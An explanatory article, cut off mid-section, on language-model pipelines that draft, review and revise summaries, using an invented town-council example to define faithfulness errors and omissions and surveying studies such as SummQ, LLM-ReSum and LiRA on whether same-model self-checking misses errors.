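# Language-model pipelines that write and review summaries, and whether self-checking inflates their quality

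## Summaries, their errors, and what it means to check one

Automatic summarization uses software to turn a long document into a short one. Much of that software now runs on large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text and produce new text a fragment at a time. Hospitals use them to condense patient charts and draft discharge summaries, and companies use them to summarize contracts, reports and meeting records. The summaries read fluently even when they are wrong, so a reader who hasn't read the original is unlikely to notice a mistake.

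For that reason, many systems add a check. One run of a model drafts the summary, another looks for errors, and the draft goes back for revision. Designers often justify the extra step by arguing that a model checking its own work misses errors and overrates the result, and that a separate reviewer does better. Testing that argument requires defining what counts as an error and what makes a reviewer separate.

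### Kinds of summary error

A summary is faithful if the source document supports everything in it. An invented example helps to show how a summary can fall short. Here are the minutes of a town council:

> Aldermere Town Council, 4 March. Seven of nine councillors attended.
> 1. The Mill Street library will close for roof repairs on 14 April and reopen in September. The council approved £82,000 for the work by five votes to two.
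> 2. Councillor Osei reported that bus route 6 carried 11 percent fewer passengers last year than the year before. The council asked the operator for passenger figures for each stop.
> 3. The council voted to raise the price of a resident's parking permit from £40 to £55 a year, starting on 1 June.

And here is a model's summary of them:

> The Mill Street library will close for roof repairs on 24 April. The council approved £82,000 for the work. Passenger numbers on bus route 6 fell by 11 percent because of higher fares. The council asked the operator for figures by stop.

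The summary's date contradicts the minutes, where it is 14 April. The minutes neither support nor contradict the phrase "because of higher fares". Higher fares may have driven passengers away, and a councillor who knows the town might agree with the sentence. The phrase is still unfaithful, because a reader would assume the council heard this at the meeting.

The summary also leaves out the parking decision, which will cost residents money. This is an omission, meaning important content from the source is missing. What counts as important is partly a matter of judgement. The attendance figure is missing too, but few readers would mind.

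A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is correct. If the model had spent three sentences on the bus figures and mentioned the library closure only in a closing clause, the summary would have distorted the meeting's emphasis. This kind of error is the hardest to judge, because careful people can disagree about what a meeting was mainly about.

Researchers usually call both contradictions and unsupported statements "hallucinations". Both appear in the datasets of machine-written text that researchers use to test hallucination detectors. *Averaging Bias* (2026), a paper on how people annotate faithfulness, lists a football summary in which Barcelona are six points clear, although according to the article the manager is six games away from winning the title. Another text in its list attributes cloud services to a company called Saffron Edge and cites a passage as support,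 but the source never mentions the company.

The categories can overlap. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on summaries of patient charts. One summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as "severe" where the chart had "moderate". The paper classifies this as a hallucination, but it also contradicts the chart and, like distorted emphasis, makes the condition look more urgent than it is.

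### Agents, generators and reviewers

An agent is a language model running with its own instructions and context. The context is the text the model takes as input when it produces an answer: the instructions, any documents, and the conversation so far. Two agents may run the same model, just as two open windows may belong to the same word processor.

The generator drafts or revises the summary, and the reviewer looks for faults in the draft and reports them. In self-verification, the model that wrote the summary also checks it. This is called same-session review if it happens in the conversation that produced the draft, and fresh-session review if it happens in a new conversation without the drafting history. In cross-model review, a different model checks the summary.

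An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares texts. A designer can use one inside a pipeline to decide whether a draft is good enough, or outside it to measure how well the whole pipeline works. The same model can generate, review and judge a summary, even if a diagram of the system shows three separate components. Judges may show self-preference, a tendency to favour their own output more than its quality warrants.

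### Four meanings of "separate"

A designer who wants a separate reviewer for the council summary could have any of four changes in mind.

The easiest way to add a check is to continue the conversation that produced the summary and tell the same model to take on a new role as the council's fact-checker. Its context still contains the draft and any working that led to the date of 24 April.

With a new session, the designer pastes the minutes and the summary into an empty conversation, so the same model reviews the draft without the history behind it. But if the model's training disposes it to supply a cause for every falling number, it will still have that disposition in the new session.

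A new model has different training, perhaps at a different company, and may or may not share the disposition. Two models can have what researchers call correlated errors, meaning that they make or overlook the same mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent.

The remaining possibility is to give the reviewer a new source of evidence rather than change the reviewer itself. No reviewer can establish from the four-sentence summary alone that the date is wrong, since 24 April is as plausible a day for closing a library as 14 April. Nor can it tell that the council voted on parking. With the minutes in its context, the reviewer could find all three errors. A designer could also supply the recording of the meeting, which would allow the reviewer to check the minutes themselves.

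These changes are independent of one another. Sending only the summary to another company's model changes the role, the session and the model, but also removes the evidence. Telling the original model, in the same conversation, to compare each date with the minutes changes almost nothing, but the model can still find the wrong date. If researchers compare a self-check in the old conversation with a check by a different model in a new one, and the different model does better, they cannot tell whether the model or the new conversation explains the better result.

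### Scoring a reviewer

A reviewer might flag the date, the cause, and the sum of £82,000 as errors in the council summary, even though the sum is correct. The reviewer might also miss that the summary omits the parking decision.

Recall is the share of real errors that the reviewer finds. It found two of the three real errors, so its recall is 2/3, or 67 percent. Precision is the share of its findings that are real errors. Two of its three findings were real, so its precision is also 67 percent. The figures match only because the number of findings happens to equal the number of real errors. A reviewer that reported only the date error would have a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 33 percent.

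In a pipeline that revises its drafts, low recall leaves existing errors in place, while low precision can introduce new ones. For example, a generator that acts on the complaint about £82,000 may replace a correct figure with a wrong one.

Researchers often fold the two measures into a single number, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The reviewer with two correct findings and one false alarm has an F1 of 0.67. The timid reviewer has an F1 of 0.50, although the plain average of its 100 percent precision and 33 percent recall is also 67 percent. F1 is closer to the lower of the two, so a reviewer cannot score well by excelling at one and neglecting the other.

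Balanced accuracy suits a different task, in which the reviewer labels each item on a fixed list as faulty or sound. It is the average of the share of faulty items the reviewer flags and the share of sound items it passes. Researchers use it because errors are often rare. If 95 of 100 summaries are sound, a reviewer that passes all 100 is right 95 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, no better than random guessing.

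The score also depends on what counts as an item. If each sentence is an item, the council summary has two faulty items (the date and the cause) and two sound ones. The reviewer flagged both faulty sentences and one sound one, so its balanced accuracy is the average of 100 and 50 percent, or 75 percent. This calculation leaves out the missing parking decision, because an omission belongs to no sentence in the summary.

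Researchers lose detail in a similar way when they label whole summaries. According to *Averaging Bias*, one part of the test collection DiverSumm counts a scientific summary as faithful only if most annotators gave it a perfect score. Under such a rule, a summary with one minor error can get the same label as one that is mostly invented.

### How often summaries contain errors

In a clinical trial by Grolleau and colleagues, published in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026, a tool running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted summaries of patients' hospital stays. Hughes, a health-technology journalist, reported that physicians gave detailed feedback on 100 of these summaries and noted omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and hallucinations in 2 percent. Across 384 discharges, the physicians used the tool's text in their final note 57 percent of the time, according to epocrates'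 *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Because they gave feedback during ordinary work, they probably missed some errors, so the true error rates may be higher.

A preprint of August 2026 by Bodanki, Capone, Hazare and colleagues reports a much worse figure for Epic IP Insights, a summarization tool inside the patient-record software of a seven-hospital system. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), which does not name the underlying model, an automatic detector split each summary into small factual units and checked them. It flagged 11.79 percent of the 40,452 units in 671 summaries as hallucinations, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary.

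The detector is the weak point, because the researchers compared it with physicians' verdicts on only five summaries. The two agreed on 96.95 percent of 295 units. If that rate of disagreement held throughout and every disagreement went in the same direction, the true share could be as low as 9 percent or as high as 15. Five summaries are weak evidence even for that range. Yesil Science writes that nearly one in eight clinical facts "was fabricated", which treats the detector's flags as confirmed.

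The tool also used an average of 5.8 percent of the available patient notes. Hospital charts repeat much of their content, so this figure can't be read directly as an omission rate, but the tool could still have left out a lot. When it produced a summary a second time, the two versions matched in meaning in only 37.9 percent of 385 pairs, so finding no errors in one version is weak evidence that the next has none.

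Outside medicine, the best-known figures come from a leaderboard that the company Vectara relaunched in late 2025. Models summarize more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, finance, sport and technology, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A detector called HHEM gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3 percent. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer and more capable model, had a rate of 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4 all exceeded 10 percent. Rates were higher for technical articles than for simple ones and tended to rise with article length.

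No person counted these errors either. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Vectara's researchers had already pointed out limitations in current detectors and built FaithJudge, an LLM judge that works from hand-labelled examples of hallucination. The relaunched leaderboard still relies on HHEM, which Vectara also sells. The leaderboard's rates are more useful for ranking models on the same articles than for estimating how many summaries are wrong.

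These percentages can't be compared without checking the unit each one uses. Hallucination rates in studies of medical summarization range from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The low figure matches the per-sentence rate that Asgari, Montaña-Brown, Dubois and colleagues (2025) report in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, where clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from an experiment in writing clinical notes. At that rate, a 30-sentence note would have a 36 percent chance of containing at least one hallucination if errors occurred independently.

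In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Kornblith and colleagues (2025) counted the summaries that contained hallucinations, rather than the sentences, and found them in 42 percent of those written by GPT-4, now an old model. The two results look very different but may describe similar performance. Severity varies as well. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that 44 percent of the hallucinations in the sentence-level study were significant enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or management, while Kornblith and colleagues rated the average potential for harm at 0.57 on a scale up to 7.

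In studies that counted both omissions and hallucinations, omissions were usually more common. Asgari and colleagues found an omission rate of 3.45 percent, more than double their hallucination rate, and GPT-4's emergency summaries left out relevant information in 47 percent of cases. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a study at a Dutch hospital, had eight clinicians rate 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which came from a model. The model's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete, scoring 4.5 out of 5 for completeness against the physicians' 5. Detectors such as HHEM do not pick up that difference, and a reviewer that checks a summary one sentence at a time will not notice an omission such as the parking permits.

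## How pipelines draft, review and revise a summary

To correct the date of the library closure in the council summary, an agent in the pipeline first has to detect that the draft contains a fault. An agent then has to describe the fault in what researchers call a critique, for example by writing that the minutes give 14 April, not 24 April. Finally, an agent has to revise the text without damaging the parts that were right.

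Each step can fail on its own. A reviewer might give the draft a low mark for accuracy without finding the wrong date. Or it might describe the error exactly, but the generator might drop the £82,000 while correcting the date. A revision can also succeed without any critique, because the generator may write a better summary just by reading the minutes again. Pipelines differ in which agent does each step and what that agent sees, and some, such as MAMM-Refine, base their whole design on how the steps are divided among agents.

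### The first review loops

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained individual models to write, critique and revise summaries. They collected more than 6,000 requests, each for a summary of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Paid labellers marked summaries as flawed or sound, wrote critiques, and wrote improved versions. The researchers trained each model on all of these tasks together. In an example from the paper, a summary sets a story about a hard-working king in a medieval kingdom. The critique points out that the setting is a video game, and the revised summary places the kingdom in Minecraft.

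The main experiment measured whether critiques help people find flaws in summaries of longer passages. Some labellers were given eight model-written critiques, and they found about 50 percent more flaws than those without. Some summaries contained a flaw that other labellers had deliberately hidden, and the model's critiques raised the share of these flaws found from 27 to 45 percent. The writers of these summaries judged 71 percent of the critiques from assisted labellers valid, compared with 73 percent from unassisted labellers, so the extra findings were not mainly false alarms. Most of the model's critiques concerned missing content.

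Critiques helped less with revision. The researchers compared revisions based on a critique with direct revisions, for which the model saw only the passage and the old summary. Critiques gave an advantage only when the model wrote several, scored them for helpfulness and used the best one. With a similar amount of computation, writing several direct revisions and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well. Small models improved little or not at all with either method. Some of the apparent benefit of review may therefore come from extra attempts, so a fair test of a reviewer has to give the unreviewed system the same number of attempts.

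Saunders and colleagues also found signs that their models detected flaws they left out of their critiques, and this gap did not clearly shrink as the models grew. A reviewer that returns only written complaints may therefore leave out faults that the same model would flag if asked a yes-or-no question.

*Self-Refine* (2023), by Madaan and colleagues, uses one ordinary language model without special training. The model gets separate prompts to write a draft, give feedback on it and revise it using that feedback. The feedback and revision steps repeat until the process meets a stopping condition. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two examples, a maximum number of rounds and a quality level that no longer changes. Self-Refine's examples of tasks include making a chat reply more engaging and making a piece of code faster. A model can judge much of that from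 the output alone, but a summary also has to match its source document.

Zhang, Liu and Zhang (2023), in *SummIt*, applied the loop to news summaries. Their generator and reviewer both ran gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, with different instructions. If x is the source and yᵢ the current draft, one round has two steps:

eᵢ = Reviewer(x, yᵢ)

yᵢ₊₁ = Generator(x, eᵢ)

The reviewer reads both the source and the draft. Its feedback can be to add, remove or rephrase information, shorten the summary, or leave it unchanged. Restricting feedback to these instructions worked much better than allowing free-form comments. The loop ends when the feedback is to leave the summary unchanged or the rounds run out. Zhang and colleagues also report that separating the generator and reviewer roles improved results, but they give no figures. Both agents ran the same model, so any improvement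 came from their separate roles and instructions.

Revision raised the scores from the loop's own evaluator far more than it raised people's ratings. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the evaluator's average score rose from 3.46 out of 5 for a single draft to 4.33 after revision, while people's overall rating rose from 4.01 to 4.09. But when people saw the output of five systems side by side, they picked the revised summary 52 percent of the time and the single draft 34 percent of the time.

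Annotators who examined individual edits found that about 90 percent followed the reviewer's feedback. After two or more rounds, however, only 50 to 60 percent of the edits improved the summary, and that share fell as the rounds went on. Zhang and colleagues call this over-correction, meaning that the reviewer's feedback keeps leading to changes that no longer help. For example, the feedback on a summary about winter pressure on Welsh hospitals was to save space by removing the two hospitals that had already cancelled operations, a detail that readers in Wales might want.

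In a further experiment, the researchers used a program to extract simple facts from the source and gave them to the model. They measured faithfulness with FactCC, an automatic check of whether a summary is consistent with its source. On BBC news articles, single drafts scored 28.00 without the extracted facts and 51.68 with them. The review loop scored 36.00 without the facts and 47.24 with them, so when the model had the facts, review lowered the FactCC score. However, the loop's own evaluator scored the combination at 4.95, up from 3.85 for single drafts with facts.

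### A single loop with a passing score

*LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stops revising when a draft reaches a passing score, rather than leaving the reviewer to decide when to stop. The generator drafts a summary. An evaluator reads the source and the draft, then scores the draft from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, explaining each score in a sentence or two. If every score is at least 4, the pipeline returns the draft. Otherwise it sends the generator the source, the low scores and their explanations, and the generator writes a new draft for the evaluator to score.

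Here the score is used to detect problems, and the explanation serves as the critique. The revision instructions also give the generator the passing mark as a target, which is at least 4 on every dimension.

The pipeline allows three rounds. If no draft passes, it returns the one with the best lowest score. In symbols, where qᵢ(t) is the score of draft t on dimension i, it picks the t that maximizes minᵢ qᵢ(t). Suppose the council summary received these invented scores:

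| Draft | Clarity | Accuracy | Coverage | Overall | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| First revision | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Second revision | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The pipeline would return the first revision, although the second has a higher average (4.0 against 3.75). The rule prevents the pipeline from selecting a polished and accurate draft that leaves out the parking decision. As published, the algorithm then writes a third revision and stops without scoring it, so it can never return that revision.

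Most first drafts in the experiments left the loop little to improve. Nguyen and colleagues used news articles, scientific papers and patents, and the first drafts' average scores already ranged from 4.07 to 4.72. Across all summaries, the loop raised no average by more than 0.5 percent. The large gains came from summaries that started below 4.0. In that group, accuracy rose 33 percent, from 3.00 to 4.00, for both patents and medical papers from PubMed. Coverage rose 39 percent, from 3.00 to 4.17, for Daily Mail articles.

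The paper does not give the size of this group, but the averages suggest that it was small. Accuracy for CNN articles rose by 1.05 points within the group and by about 0.02 points across all CNN summaries. If the loop did not change the other summaries, the group made up about 2 percent of the total. For PubMed, every average in the group is a multiple of one third (3.00, 3.33, 3.67, 4.00, 4.33), which would be the case if the group held just three summaries with whole-number scores.

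The scores also appear to come from the evaluator inside the loop. That evaluator sends a draft back until every score reaches 4 or the rounds run out. This stopping rule would produce a final average slightly above 4 even if the revisions did little, and returning the best-scored draft can inflate the result further. The paper does not name the model that wrote the summaries or the one that scored them in the loop.

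The human evaluation is better evidence. The researchers drew 30 documents from each of three collections, and three graduate students compared the first draft with the final version without knowing which was which. After the removal of one incomplete submission, 89 documents and 267 judgments remained. The students preferred the final version overall in 89 percent of cases. They preferred it for coverage in 97 percent, for accuracy in 62 percent and for clarity in 46 percent. The loop seems to have been good at restoring missing content and less reliable at correcting what was already there. (One of the paper's tables gives the number of evaluators as 29, while the text gives three.)

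These preferences are hard to reconcile with the scores. The 90 documents were a random sample, so if the loop revised only a few percent of summaries, most pairs would have contained the same text twice, and the students could not have preferred the final version in 89 percent of cases. Either the loop revised far more summaries in this test, or the researchers chose the pairs in a way the paper does not describe.

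The paper separately tests how closely model evaluators agree with people. Three small open models scored summaries from seven datasets, and the researchers combined the scores in several ways. On news summaries, the models' majority vote had a correlation of 0.84 with people's accuracy ratings (1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none), while the best older metric reached 0.65. On long government reports, the combined coverage scores had almost no correlation with people's (at most 0.02), but an older metric, SummaC, reached 0.58. A revision loop that relied on these coverage scores would revise good summaries of long reports and pass incomplete ones more or less at random.

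### Teams of generators, reviewers and quiz writers

Long documents are the target of SummQ, a system from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Alibaba. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz*, do not rely on a coverage score to reveal what a summary has left out. They set it a quiz. In the full version of the system, with three agents in each role, a round runs as follows:

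1. Three generators each draft a summary of the document independently.
2. One agent merges the three drafts into a single summary, and another picks the best of the three originals.
3. The generators vote between the merged summary and the best original.
4. Three quiz writers go through the same drafting, merging and voting. They produce 30 questions with answers: ten multiple-choice, ten true-or-false and ten short-answer.
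5. Three reviewers independently check the summary against the document and the quiz. They look for missing facts, unsupported or contradictory statements, excessive length and unclear language. Another three reviewers check the quiz.
6. If two reviewers report the same fault, it goes straight onto the list of issues. If only one reports it, all three argue for keeping or discarding it and then vote.
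7. An agent called the examinee takes the quiz with only the summary to work from.
8. The generators receive the list of issues and the questions that the examinee got wrong, and the next round begins.

The process ends when nobody has a complaint or after three rounds.

Reviewers normally need the source, but the examinee is useful because it has only the summary. In the council example, a quiz writer with the minutes might ask what a resident's parking permit will cost from June. The summary doesn't include the price, so the examinee fails the question and the review can report that specific omission.

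However, the quiz writers also learn which questions the examinee got wrong, and they revise the quiz in the same round as the generators revise the summary. The parking question could disappear from the quiz without the answer ever being added to the summary. Wang and colleagues report that the examinee's answers became more accurate from round to round, but that is weak evidence of better summaries because both the quiz writers and the generators had seen the failed questions.

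The paper's main measure is ROUGE-1, which counts the words that a summary shares with one written by a person. The table gives the scores on three collections, along with the average cost per film script:

| System | Film scripts (MENSA) | Books (BookSum) | Government reports (GovReport) | Cost per film script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a single prompt | 25.78 | 23.02 | 31.42 | $0.18 |
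| SummQ, one agent per role | 39.30 | 33.33 | 48.71 | $1.95 |
| SummQ, three agents per role | 41.58 | 44.62 | 52.79 | $14.45 |

The full version costs 80 times as much as the single prompt. On film scripts it does only slightly better than the version with one agent per role, but on books the extra agents account for about half of the improvement.

ROUGE-1 is a poor measure of faithfulness. Changing 14 April to 24 April in the council summary would barely change the score. The score also depends on length, since a summary much shorter than the human-written one cannot contain many of its words.

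A run that stopped after one round matters more for judging the reviewers. The generators never received the reviewers' complaints in that run, because there was no second round. The film summaries still scored 38.14, compared with 25.78 for the single prompt. Two more rounds raised the score to 41.58, and a fourth and fifth added practically nothing. Drafting, merging and voting therefore accounted for nearly four fifths of the improvement.

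The study's LLM judges gave similar results. A GPT-5 judge compared pairs of film summaries in both orders. It preferred SummQ to GPT-4o in 77 percent of cases after one round and 80 percent after three. Against o3, an OpenAI model trained for reasoning, the figure rose from 66 to 74 percent. The review rounds seem to have helped, but they added only modestly to the lead SummQ already had from the drafting stage.

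Wang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed or enlarged. Without the quiz writers, quiz reviewers and examinee, the ROUGE-1 score on film scripts fell by 5.00 points in the version with one agent per role and by 2.09 points in the full version. The quiz apparently matters less when several generators and reviewers can make up for one another's gaps. In another test, the researchers started with one agent per role and tripled one role at a time. Tripling the summary reviewers raised the score from 39.30 to 41.20, slightly more than tripling any other role did. On BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, extra summary generators helped more than extra reviewers. The researchers did not test the system without summary reviewers, so the reviewers' total contribution is unknown.

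For the human evaluation, five doctoral students compared summaries of 20 papers from their own field, natural language processing. They preferred SummQ to GPT-4o in 88 percent of comparisons and to o3 in 82 percent. But the students noted that SummQ's summaries were much longer, averaging 2,084 words compared with 982 for GPT-4o and 1,450 for o3. When the researchers had GPT-4o shorten SummQ's summaries to an average of 1,573 words, the preference fell to 65 percent over GPT-4o and 60 percent over o3. Shortening the summaries removed much of SummQ's lead, but it may also have cut useful content. The students made a single choice based on informativeness, coherence and factuality, so the percentages do not measure factual accuracy separately.

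### SummQ and self-verification

Wang and colleagues present SummQ as an improvement on earlier multi-agent summarizers, many of which, they write, "rely on self-verification, leading to biases and missed errors". They make this claim in one sentence of their related-work survey and don't test it in their experiments. To test it, they would need to build a version of SummQ in which each generator checks its own draft, then count the errors that this version and the normal one miss. The paper includes no such version and no count of missed errors.

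SummQ's standard version also relies on self-verification, because every agent in it runs GPT-4o. In this fresh-session review, each summary reviewer receives its own instructions, the document, the quiz and the finished summary, but not the drafting history. If GPT-4o tends to misread a certain kind of passage, all three generators and all three reviewers may misread it, and their votes will not reveal the mistake. The new roles and the quiz may still make this check better than one done in the drafting conversation, but the experiments do not show whether they do.

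In an appendix, teams that combined GPT-4o with two of GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 scored between 48.06 and 49.42 on ROUGE-1 for film scripts, well above the all-GPT-4o team's 41.58. Wang and colleagues credit the models' complementary strengths, but the added models are also stronger than GPT-4o, and a team made up only of GPT-4.1 scored 49.17. The mixed teams scored at least 63.42 on BERTScore, compared with 60.95 for the GPT-4.1 team, so variety may have some value of its own. The added models served as generators, quiz writers and reviewers all at once, so the result is weak evidence on whether cross-model review finds more errors.

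### Limits on what reviewers and editors may do

*LiRA* (Go, Ly and colleagues, 2025) produces literature reviews, which summarize dozens of scientific papers at once. One agent drafts an outline, and others write sections of about 1,000 words each. An editor then smooths the assembled text. It may change wording and transitions but not factual content. This restriction guards against new errors at a late stage, but it also prevents the editor from correcting any false claims it finds.

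A separate reviewer checks the content of outlines and sections against criteria adapted from guidelines for human authors: completeness, transparency, clarity and contribution. If a section falls short, the reviewer gives feedback and the pipeline regenerates the section, for up to three rounds. The paper presents the reviewer as a way to improve factual accuracy but does not state whether it sees the source papers. Without them, it could detect confusing or internally incomplete sections, but not misreported results.

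All of LiRA's agents run gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Because a model might favour its own text during revision, Go and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different reviewer, Google's small open model gemma3:4b. The scores hardly changed. A measure of how well the cited papers support the text rose from 0.76 to 0.77 on computer-science reviews and stayed at 0.73 on reviews from other fields. Go and colleagues take this as a sign that the pipeline works with different models, but they acknowledge that their metrics cannot measure how much bias the swap removed. Similar scores would also be expected if the reviewer had little influence on the text. A run without a reviewer would have shown whether it did, but the paper's only ablation removed the editor.

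LiRA's citation measure uses gpt-4o-mini, the same model its writer uses, to decide whether a cited abstract supports a claim. Prometheus 2, an open model built for evaluation, graded coverage, structure and relevance. Human experts compared 30 snippets with passages from published reviews and scored another 15 alongside snippets from a rival system. They favoured LiRA over the human authors in the set of 30, but they judged only a title, an outline and a short extract, too little to establish whether a review represents its sources correctly.

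Shen and Guo (2026), in *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization*, restrict the reviewers even more. Two agents, an expert and an editor, read the article and the draft but can only ask questions. The expert asks up to five about the content, such as what the article's key terms are. The editor asks up to four yes-or-no questions about language and consistency with the article. The generator answers each question from the article and decides whether to revise the draft. After each revision, another agent compares the old and new versions in random order and keeps the better one.

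In the council example, the editor might ask whether the summary gets any dates wrong. The editor need not have noticed the wrong date, because the generator has to find it by comparing its draft with the minutes. No agent writes a critique, which avoids the danger of the generator revising the draft in response to a separate reviewer's false complaint. However, the method depends on the generator answering "yes" when its own text is wrong.

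The experiments used 300 scientific articles and three models (Llama 3.1 in two sizes and DeepSeek-R1). Each run apparently used the same model for every role. FactCC scores were higher than for a single draft in four of the six combinations of model and dataset. They fell in both combinations that used the larger Llama model, including from 61.00 to 50.67 on arXiv papers. Shen and Guo suspect that reduced numerical precision on their hardware caused that model's weaker results. One of the four gains is also doubtful, because the smaller Llama model has identical baseline scores on both datasets, probably through a copying error.

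In most cases, three or four of the expert's questions and two or three of the editor's led to a revision that the comparing agent chose over the earlier draft. The model was judging its own drafts, and no person checked whether the new ones were more accurate.

### Who writes, who reviews and who grades

The standard versions of SummQ and LiRA use the same model to generate and review text, and the Expert-Editor framework appears to do so too. LLM-ReSum does not name its models. The reviewer in these systems is therefore usually the same model given a different role and instructions. The grading varies more, but no study had people count the errors left in the final summaries.

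| System | Generator model | Reviewer model | What the reviewer sees | Who graded the final summaries | Whether people checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-ReSum, by Nguyen and colleagues | Not named | Not named | Source and draft | An evaluator model, apparently the one in the loop | Yes: three students compared versions for 89 documents |
| SummQ, by Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Reviewers: source, draft and quiz. Examinee: draft and quiz questions only | ROUGE and BERTScore; GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 as judges | Yes: five doctoral students, 20 papers |
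| LiRA, by Go and colleagues | gpt-4o-mini | gpt-4o-mini; gemma3:4b in one test | Outlines and sections; access to the source papers not stated | ROUGE and related measures; Prometheus 2; gpt-4o-mini for citations | In part: experts judged 30 and 15 snippets |
| Expert-Editor, by Shen and Guo | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B or DeepSeek-R1 | Apparently the same as the generator | Source and draft | ROUGE, BERTScore and FactCC | No |

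## Why a check misses errors even with the source at hand

Wang and colleagues do not explain why self-verification should lead to missed errors. Research on self-correction offers an argument with three premises:

1. Errors in a text are hard for any language model to detect.
2. They are especially hard to detect for the model that made them.
3. A revision cannot fix an error that no agent has detected.

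If all three hold, a model that checks its own drafts will leave many errors in them. But if the errors are simply hard to find, a separate reviewer will miss them too. The case for a separate reviewer depends on whether a model has more trouble finding errors in its own drafts, and how much more.

### Claim-by-claim checking

A common way to check faithfulness is to split the summary into short claims, find the passage of the source that bears on each claim, and decide whether the passage supports it. The checker can be a general language model or a smaller one trained only for that decision. Applied to the council summary, the method gives six claims:

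| Claim in the summary | What the minutes contain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Mill Street library will close for roof repairs | The same statement | Supported |
| The closure starts on 24 April | A closure date of 14 April | Contradicted |
| The council approved £82,000 for the repairs | The same sum, with the vote | Supported |
| Bus route 6 lost 11 percent of its passengers | The same figure | Supported |
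| Higher fares caused the loss | Nothing about fares | Unsupported |
| The council asked the operator for figures by stop | The same request | Supported |

The checker can go wrong at each step. If it doesn't split the bus sentence into separate claims, it will find a passage that supports most of the sentence and may accept the invented cause along with the correct figure. If it doesn't replace "the work" in the summary with "the repairs", the term used in the table, it can't tell what the £82,000 was for. In a long document, it may also retrieve the wrong passage, such as one that gives the closing date of another library.

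The table has no row for parking permits because the summary makes no claim about them. To find omissions, the checker has to work in reverse, splitting the minutes into facts and looking for each one in the summary. But the summary also omits the attendance figure, the vote and the reopening date, so the checker needs a way to decide which missing facts matter.

### Detection of added, altered and missing content

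The best recent evidence on this difference comes from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes from transcripts of consultations. One note in each pair was clean, and the other contained a single planted error, which was a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. An LLM judge read one note at a time alongside the transcript. The researchers tried eight designs, varying whether the judge checked only faithfulness or also completeness, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

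The first measure was how often a judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

A pipeline in use has no clean copy of the same note for comparison, so the researchers also counted how often each design flagged a note judged on its own. Among the designs that gave scores, the best flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with omissions and 6.5 percent of the clean ones. Designs that gave a yes-or-no verdict on completeness flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with omissions and 32 percent of the clean ones.

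These judges all used one model from OpenAI's GPT family with reasoning switched off, so it answered without first writing out intermediate steps. With a model from Google's Gemini family, one design flagged about 20 percent of the notes with omissions and fewer than 4 percent of the clean ones. Users cannot switch off reasoning in that model, so either the reasoning or the change of model could explain the improvement. The Gemini model still did far better on added and altered content than on omissions.

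A judge can catch some altered content without using the source. Fox and colleagues tested their best design, without a source document, on medical texts in which physicians had labelled errors. It caught 51 percent of the errors at a false-alarm rate of 10 percent. This ability is useful in medicine, but it doesn't help with a plausible error such as the library date.

One explanation for why models miss omissions is that attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input as it produces each word, has nothing to weigh where a sentence is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a complete text and a copy with some lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. On poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an F1 of 73.5 percent and GPT-4.1-mini 30.2 percent. When the researchers instead inserted lines that did not belong, both models found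 them with an F1 of about 99.5 percent.

Marking each gap with a placeholder improved performance by an average of 35.7 percent. Fu and colleagues take this as support for the attention explanation, but a placeholder also shows where the gap is, which would make the task easier even if attention weren't the cause. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may well do better at a mechanical task like comparing two copies of a poem. Finding an omission in a summary is harder, because a summary rewords its source and leaves most of it out on purpose.

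People may not have the same difficulty with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### A strong judge that was weak on omissions

A model that judges well in general can still be poor at noticing omissions. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges to pick the better of two answers to questions from medicine, law, mathematics and other fields. One answer in each pair contained a planted error: an invented fact, a reversed logical relation, an overstated claim, or the omission of an important condition, such as when a treatment is unsafe.

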